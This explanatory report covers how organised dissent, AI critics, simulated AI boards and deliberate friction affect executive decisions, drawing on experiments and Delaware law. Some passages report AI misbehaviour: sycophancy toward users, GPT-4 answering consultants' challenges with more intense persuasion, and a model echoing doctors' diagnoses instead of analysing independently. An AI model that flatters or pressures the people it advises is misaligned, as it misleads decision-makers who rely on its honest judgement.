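Kristersson asked AI assistants whether his government should think the complete opposite. Companies have long appointed people to do a similar job, arguing against a plan that everyone else supports. Experiments suggest that organised disagreement can improve decisions, but that a critic who is playing a part is less useful than one who means it. An assistant told to object is also playing a part, so its objections may be less useful too.

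### Two ways to organise a disagreement

In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group argues against the plan and doesn't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two groups develop opposing plans from opposing assumptions, then debate them before anyone decides. In the acquisition example, a devil's advocate would attack the price and the promised savings. Dialectical inquiry would need a second team with a rival plan, such as spending the money on a new factory to win the competitor's customers.

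Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. In their laboratory study, each group used one of the three methods on a business strategy problem. Both forms of debate led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily, which matters to a chief executive who needs the same people to carry it out.

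*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used new data to explain the gain. Groups that debated did significantly better than the average of their members working alone, while consensus groups did not. Debate apparently helped groups use more of what their members knew.

Later studies disagree about which method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports experiments with business students and experienced managers in which dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term results and satisfied people most. The case for structured debate is therefore stronger than the case for either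 format.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

A group whose members all agree can still stage a debate, and researchers have asked whether staged dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on a compensation case. Each participant learned that two other people shared her preference for a low payment. A third person either agreed too or argued for a high payment. When he argued for a high payment, participants believed either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted his arguments, so they were identical in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held.

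Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) then tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. In one version his true opinion matched the side he had to argue, in another it didn't, and in a third nobody knew. People produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than in any of the three versions. So the assignment itself seems to weaken the argument, even when the advocate believes it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

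Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed from the start, and asked some groups to use devil's advocacy.

The chief executive would therefore probably learn more by asking the finance chief, who doubts the deal, than by appointing the head of strategy, who likes it, to argue against it. If everyone really agrees, she has no doubter to ask, and an appointed critic may be the best option available.

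### AI critics in group discussions

Playing devil's advocate is also unpleasant. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue points they didn't believe, and notes that constant opposition strains working relationships. An AI critic avoids the second problem because it has no working relationships to strain.

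In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate prediction program gave each group a recommendation, which was often wrong. Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four types of critic. Each type challenged either the program's recommendation or the group's own majority, and either spoke once at the start or joined in throughout.

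Only the critic that kept challenging the program raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points for a yes-or-no prediction. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four critics tested, the chance that at least one would look effective by luck was well above 5%. Accuracy also improved mainly on the kinds of cases the program had been trained to handle. No critic reliably stopped groups from following wrong recommendations.

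The two critics that challenged the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, had no clear effect. People who worked with the critic that did help judged it rather harshly. Their groups were the most accurate, but they felt less successful than people with some of the other critics and thought less of their teammates' contributions. When a critic repeated itself, one participant suggested ignoring it.

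*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with GPT-5. In a task of the type Stasser and Titus had introduced, groups of three chose the best of three candidates for an academic job. For each candidate, everyone knew the same four facts, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and, when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, argued for another option. Its only information about the candidates was what people typed.

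Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate. The figure rose to 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the facilitator messaged the whole group and when it messaged each member privately. Nearly everyone received a summary and most also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show how much the criticism contributed.

Part of the gain may also come from members agreeing more often, rather than from more of them working out the right answer. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Two members who had found the right answer may have become better at persuading the third.

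The more useful measure of the range of views is how many of the six privately held facts about the best candidate came out. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, but that increase could be chance. The shared facilitator therefore helped, but most of the facts still stayed hidden, even though everyone would earn a bonus for finding the right answer and nobody had a boss in the room. Participants also liked the shared facilitator better, and some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages.

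### When the people in the room have unequal power

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI critic in groups where three members had power over the fourth. They put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the seniors that they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice of team leader or contractor and the junior towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that posted its own counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own.

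The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, went in opposite directions:

| What juniors rated | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having the AI argue with the seniors, and one said it meant they weren't the only one who stood out. But when the AI passed on the juniors' own views, the juniors had to watch the seniors dismiss them. The seniors didn't know that any of the messages came from a colleague, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

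Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference. This shows that a junior can feel better about a discussion without having much influence on it, though not that the groups chose badly, since the tasks had no right answer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports that juniors felt less isolated and that the AI had little effect on decisions. Its quotations from juniors are nearly identical to some of those in Lee and colleagues' paper, so the two are probably not separate evidence.

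None of these experiments compared an AI critic with a person who sincerely disagreed.

### Telling an assistant to argue against you

An executive working alone can tell an assistant to object, as Kelly Jones does at Cisco. The assistant will then find objections even to an excellent plan, so receiving them is no evidence that the plan is flawed. The executive has to judge each objection on its content. If she wants to know whether the assistant's assessment is unfavourable, she should ask a neutral question.

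Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports asking neutrally. The researchers had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy far more than telling the models not to be sycophantic.

Arguing against the user widens the range of views she hears if it gives her a judgement based on different grounds from those she has already heard. A suitable test would have executives list their reasons for and against a decision, let some of them consult an AI critic, and then have people who know the business count the new reasons that hold up. AISI measured how slanted the answers were, not what users learned from them. Conlon and Schwardmann came closer to such a test. They found that opposing arguments brought people's decisions closer together, but they didn't count how many of those arguments were new to the reader.

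### Panels of models and simulated boards

If one AI critic is too easy to dismiss, an executive could consult several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on predicting strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Having three advisers rather than one raised typical accuracy on two of the three tasks, from 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but having five brought no further benefit.

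Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the three advisers' majority answer.

| Task | Kept a correct answer when advisers were unanimous | Kept it when one adviser dissented | Gave up a wrong answer when advisers were unanimous | Gave it up when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
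| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority, but they also ignored a correct majority more often. If the dissent caused these differences, it would improve income predictions only when the majority was wrong in more than about 53% of such disagreements (44/83), and the threshold for the other two tasks is about 40%. However, dissent was not assigned at random, and advisers probably split more often on difficult cases.

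These advisers were small prediction programs rather than chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba had selected them to give varied answers, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Assistants from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so an executive who consults three of them may find all three agreeing more often than they should.

A simulated board goes further by giving each AI adviser a role. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, in which an AI board discussed the same business case as human boards. According to Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, six boards consisted of human executives and one of chatbots. Human experts and AI assessors judged them on eight measures, including decision quality, use of facts, participation and depth of exploration. The AI board did better than the human boards on almost all of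 them. Assessors complained that the human boards circled around options, didn't engage much with the documents and rarely set concrete targets.

The experiment had only one AI board, so it can't show how much a second one would have differed. The assessors also judged how well each board discussed the case, not whether its decision would have worked. Some of the measures were of things chatbots do by design, such as citing figures from documents and giving everyone a turn. A human board that goes back and forth between its options may be badly run, but its directors may also really disagree.

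None of the eight measures counts independent judgements. If one model plays all the directors and they read the same documents, the chief executive has heard only one independent view. Thomson Reuters describes two AI personas that interpreted the same news differently; one, a finance specialist, drew on company filings and earnings calls. Giving advisers different material is more promising than giving them different names, but this was a demonstration, and nobody measured whether it improved a decision.

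Simulated directors can also agree too readily. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tested AI agents that each held documents the others could not see. In every round, each agent recorded its real answer privately and gave the group an answer that could be different. Discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement private. An executive who reads only the simulated board's final recommendation could miss disagreement among its members, as she does among her staff.

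The researchers behind the AI board recommend using it more modestly, to rehearse a discussion and find blind spots before the real meeting. They could test whether this widens the range of views by counting the distinct concerns that human directors raise before and after seeing the simulation, and checking whether any new ones only repeat those the simulation listed.

### Summaries of what employees think

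An AI assistant could also pass on other people's criticism instead of producing its own. A chief executive can't read thousands of comments from employees, but a model can summarise them in minutes. These summaries could widen the range of views the executive hears more than any simulated critic could, because employees have information that no model has.

Suppose 400 employees comment on the planned acquisition. Three hundred worry about job losses, 97 think the price is too high, and three have heard that the competitor's engineers are leaving. A summary of the main themes would cover job losses and price but probably omit the report about the engineers, the only point the chief executive couldn't have guessed. If the 300 all read the same article about layoffs, their comments may also amount to only one independent judgement.

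A summary widens the range of views a leader hears if it brings her a distinct judgement she would not otherwise have heard, but narrows it if it replaces her meetings with staff. Researchers could test this by adding a few rare but important concerns to a large set of comments, then counting how many reach the leader through an AI summary, a human summary and a meeting.

The experiments by Córdova and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues involved small groups, so they don't settle this, but they do suggest two risks. The first is that summaries may leave out unusual points. Córdova and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the facilitator's other messages, so a good result for the whole system doesn't show that its summaries kept those points. The second is that rewording a view can remove the name of the person who held it, as it did with a junior's view in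 Lee and colleagues' experiment. A chief executive who reads that "some staff have concerns about retention" wouldn't know to ask the head of operations what his friend said. One junior also complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

### What an AI critic cannot replace

The main objection to AI critics is that they cannot replace a colleague, because they have only the information that someone has given them or written down, and the leader can switch them off. Writing about boards in *Is AI telling you the truth?*, Morrell (2026) argues that models are constrained by the information they are given. TechTarget gives the example of an executive who describes a colleague as obstructive and asks a model how to handle the situation. The model has no access to the meetings, the colleague's incentives or the executive's own behaviour. Telling it to take the colleague's side would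 produce a more balanced answer, but that answer would rest on a guess about what the colleague would say.

A leader can also end a conversation with an AI critic when she has had enough. She can ignore a finance chief too, as Kim ignored Park at Krafton, but she still has to work with him, and he can take his doubts to the board.

On the other hand, an AI critic costs little and is available in private. It also has no career to protect, so it can raise the same objection repeatedly without consequences, while an employee who criticises the chief executive's favourite plan takes a risk even when the chief executive has asked for criticism.

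Privacy has a drawback, though. When the finance chief objects in a meeting, the other advisers hear him, and one of them may decide to speak. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a single challenge to a majority frees other people, even if the challenger is wrong. An objection that only the chief executive sees on her screen can't have that effect, and nobody can ask her why she dismissed it.

An AI critic can't supply what the head of operations knows about the engineers, but it can help the chief executive look for it. If she asks what would make the acquisition fail and who would know, a good assistant may well mention the loss of key staff and suggest asking someone with contacts at the competitor. That would give her a reason to call the head of operations and a specific question to ask him.

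## Deliberate friction in decision processes

In the acquisition example, the chief executive can settle on the purchase in one evening with an assistant, before anyone who might object knows she has asked about it. A company can make that harder with deliberate friction, meaning a step added to slow a decision or expose it to challenge. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes such steps as speed bumps in work with generative AI. Unlike devil's advocacy, these steps don't require anyone to argue for a view they don't hold.

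### Friction between schedules and friction between ideas

In *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, Ottino and Uzzi (2026) distinguish two kinds of friction inside companies. Coordination friction comes from the mechanics of working together, such as scheduling, approvals and reconciling data. Cognitive friction comes from people reaching different conclusions from the same evidence because their experience or assumptions differ. They are happy for AI to remove much of the coordination friction, but warn that an agent giving a chief executive fast, coherent answers may also cut her off from people who would have challenged the question.

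Their article is a commentary and has no measurements of either kind. The distinction works well for simple cases, since nobody learns much from finding a free hour in six calendars. It is harder to apply to a review meeting, which contains both. Suppose the acquisition review spends 40 minutes on why sales and finance have different figures for the competitor's revenue. The head of sales counted orders that customers had promised by phone, and the finance chief counted only signed contracts. Their underlying disagreement is about whether those customers will stay after a takeover. An assistant could reconcile the figures overnight, but if it picked one, the meeting would be shorter and the executives would not discuss whether the customers will stay.

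The chief executive could save most of the 40 minutes and keep the argument by asking the assistant to list where the figures differ and what each side assumed. Ottino and Uzzi similarly distinguish AI that smooths over contradictions from AI that exposes them. Cancelling the meeting would be riskier, because the head of operations could lose the chance to mention the engineers. An approval can also contain both kinds of friction. The signature is paperwork, but asking for it gives the finance chief a chance to refuse.

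### Four steps a company could add

| Step | How it could widen the range of views | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down a judgement before asking AI | It preserves what a person thought before a model influenced them. | The person defends the note instead of reconsidering. |
| Delaying or withholding the AI's answer | People have time to form a view and compare it with the answer. | They wait without thinking. |
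| Requiring a named person's view before a decision is final | The leader can't skip that person, who has to take a position. | The person signs without reading, or the leader ignores the objection. |
| Making AI conversations visible to colleagues | Colleagues can see what the leader asked and what she left out. | They adopt the AI's answer or the leader's leaning. |

Letting advisers see the chief executive's conversation with the AI assistant may also encourage consultation, as Chow and colleagues' results suggest. But advisers should write down their own views before they see it, because her prompts may reveal which way she leans.

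### An early test of forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

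Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. The results for these three steps did not clearly differ, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
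| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, this implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

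Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex. The more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its tools by asking executives which ones they like could therefore remove the steps that protect them from wrong advice.

Later trials also found it easier to make people cautious than to improve their judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, then saw a language model's advice with an added safeguard, such as a disclaimer. The safeguards reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the advice.

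*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with tasks closer to office work, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, some of which contained errors. People who first answered questions about a plan's hidden assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered "what if" questions, but not clearly fewer than people who answered none. Answering both kinds brought no extra benefit. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate reviews than no questions. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. These inconsistent results give a company little reason to expect much from adding a standard set of questions to its AI tools.

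### Whether to judge before asking

Writing down a judgement before asking AI is the easiest of these steps and the one most often recommended. Some evidence supports it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both clinicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion first. But two studies of medical experts found that judging first can have drawbacks.

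Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first did not lengthen the task, but it made these radiologists less open to the views of both the AI and their colleagues.

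In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising. The difference between the 85% and 82% scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher.

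Pasting their answers into the conversation may have made the model less useful to doctors who answered first. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This happened even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. An executive who writes down her view should therefore keep it out of the prompt.

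In both studies, the AI was more accurate than the experts working alone, so holding on to a first answer was often a mistake. *Judge first, then ask* summarises an experiment by Agudo and colleagues that found a trade-off. People who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but people who saw the advice first did better when it was right.

Time matters too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents about a local issue and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers varied when they could use a chatbot. The essay scores mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

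| When the chatbot was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began alone. The individual pairwise differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two time limits is very unlikely to be. The 30-minute groups also provide the most direct evidence about the range of views. People who worked alone for 20 minutes and then used the chatbot made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided.

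The case for forming a judgment before using an assistant is stronger for a company's advisers than for its chief executive. If five advisers write down their views first, the chief executive gets five answers that no shared model has shaped. If she writes down her own preference first, she may become more attached to it, as the radiologists did. She could instead write down what would change her mind.

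Everyone should also be free to write "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy restored only some of that willingness. If an adviser records his uncertainty before asking an assistant, the chief executive at least has evidence that the question was open.

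### Requiring another person's view

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice in the usual way. It required a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

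The procedure worked because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, but an independent tie-breaker chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. The procedure did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers often made the same mistake, but it did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

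Whether a company would do better with this procedure than with the AI alone depends on how good its people are. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right with probability:

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and each executive is right 65% of the time, as in the earlier example with the finance chief. The procedure is then right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the assistant alone. If each executive is right 75% of the time, the procedure is right about 86% of the time. With an assistant this accurate, the executives need to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the procedure to be right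 more often than the assistant alone.

A tie-breaking rule would not help much with the acquisition. The chief executive leans towards buying, and if the assistant recommends buying too, the procedure ends before anyone calls the head of operations. For a decision like this, a company would do better to require views and reasons from people likely to have information nobody else has, whether or not the AI and the chief executive agree.

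Such a rule directly prevents displacement, but it can't make the leader heed what she hears, as the Krafton case showed.

### Delaware law and advice from AI

The law can also give directors a reason to consult people. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporate code says that directors who reasonably rely on experts in good faith "shall . . . be fully protected" (Uebler, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, 2020). The directors must also believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law*, 2018).

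The section also covers company records and information from officers, employees and board committees. It probably does not cover a chatbot's answer. It refers to experts as "any other person", a phrase also used in a related Delaware provision on dividends (reproduced by FindLaw). An AI model is not a person in law and has no professional standing for a director to check. California's equivalent raises the same problem because it too protects reliance only on specified people (National Law Review, 2023).

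A director could still argue that she relied on the software's maker, which is a legal person with expertise and which her own company chose carefully. This is more convincing for a specialist valuation service than for a general chatbot, whose maker has given no opinion on the deal. She could also argue that an AI-generated sales report is a company record, though this is less convincing for a recommendation to buy a competitor.

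The simplest solution is for a person to take responsibility for the analysis. If the finance chief uses an assistant, checks its work and presents the result as his own opinion, the directors are relying on an officer. They still have to pay attention, because Delaware law does not protect blind reliance (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The law therefore encourages boards to put a named person between themselves and the model. But if that person signs the assistant's memo without really checking it, the directors hear the model's view under his name.

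The law may also discourage friction. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, predicts that directors will measure their decisions against the predictions of their company's AI. If so, directors may feel they have to justify rejecting the AI's recommendation but not accepting it.

The legal pressure is fairly weak in either direction. The State of Delaware explains that its courts intervene over carelessness only when directors depart drastically from what a careful director would do. Companies can also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. There is also little precedent on AI. In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided a related question, whether a board was liable for failing to oversee AI risk.

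### AI conversations as evidence

An executive's conversations with AI can be used against her company in court. Legal privilege keeps many confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer out of court, but Sidley notes that it did not cover the ChatGPT advice in the Krafton case, because that advice did not come through a lawyer.

The risk that a court will see an executive's prompts could improve her decisions. If she imagines a judge reading her prompt, she may not ask how to get out of a contract, or may ask a lawyer instead, which adds another person's view. But the risk could also discourage her from looking for criticism. If she asks an assistant for the ten strongest objections to an acquisition and the deal fails, shareholders' lawyers could present the list as proof that she knew the risks. To avoid this, she might ask only for supporting arguments, or use a personal account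 that her colleagues can't see.

Companies that make AI conversations visible to colleagues face the same problem, because they create more records. They can reduce it by asking people to record why they rejected an objection, since a list of risks with a sensible reply to each looks much better in court than a list that nobody answered.

### The acquisition, step by step

The table shows how the chief executive and her five advisers could combine these steps. It is an illustration, and the hours are estimates.

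| Step | Time | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before using AI, all six write half a page with their view, their main reason and where it came from, and anything the others may not know. | 30 minutes each | 3 |
| An analyst opens a new conversation and asks an assistant a neutral question. He attaches the bank's presentation and the files on the last two takeovers, but none of the notes. | 2 hours | 2 |
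| The chief executive reads the notes, then the assistant's answer, and lists the disagreements. | 1 hour | 1 |
| She talks privately with the finance chief and the head of operations. | 30 minutes with each | 2 |
| All six meet to discuss the list, with the AI conversation open to everyone. | 90 minutes each | 9 |
| The finance chief and the head of operations record whether their objections still stand, and she replies in writing before signing. | 10 minutes each | 0.5 |

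The added steps take 8.5 of the 17.5 hours, since the meeting would probably have happened anyway. The notes would show that three advisers took their reason from the same presentation. If the head of operations leaves the engineers out of his note, he can still mention them in the private conversation.

The chief executive reads the notes before the assistant's answer so that half a page from a colleague doesn't look trivial next to a polished analysis. If she disagrees with the assistant, she should discuss it with a person instead of arguing in the chat. *Judge first, then ask* describes a study of 72 consultants in which GPT-4 responded to challenges and fact-checking with more intense persuasion.

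### When friction costs more than it saves

Suppose an hour of an executive's time costs $500. The 8.5 added hours then cost $4,250. If a bad acquisition would lose the company $10 million, the steps break even if they prevent one bad deal in about 2,350 decisions. This estimate leaves out the cost of delay and the chance that the steps stop a good deal, but the margin is large. For a decision that could lose $5,000 at most, the same steps would have to prevent a mistake at least 85% of the time.

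Reversible decisions need less friction for a similar reason. If a company can test a new price in one shop for two weeks and change it back, it will probably learn more from the test than from six written opinions.

Friction is harder to use in urgent decisions, because people may most need protection from the AI's influence when they have no time for it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists' assessments moved further towards AI advice under time pressure. But in Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who had 10 minutes and were made to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays. A chief executive with 10 minutes to respond to a factory fire should probably ask the assistant immediately, then use the time she saves to call the person at the site.

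Even when there is time, more friction is not always better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on pauses in conversations with AI, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. In a trial reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), an assistant that prompted people to reflect made the task longer, and drop-out rates differed between the groups. Executives can't drop out of a company's decision process as easily, but they can ask the assistant on their phones before writing notes that are meant to be independent.

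A step can also become a formality that no longer affects decisions. If the finance chief has approved all of the last 40 proposals, they may have been good, or he may have stopped reading them. The chief executive can check whether his comments ever changed a price or a condition, and whether they contain anything not already in the assistant's memo. If they don't, she could ask for his view before the assistant writes the memo, or stop requiring it for small purchases so that he has time to read the proposals for large ones. In an interview with Freshworks, the management scholar Robert Sutton advises leaders to slow down when a problem is so complicated that people feel confused or overwhelmed. That advice suits many acquisitions better than routine purchases such as office chairs.
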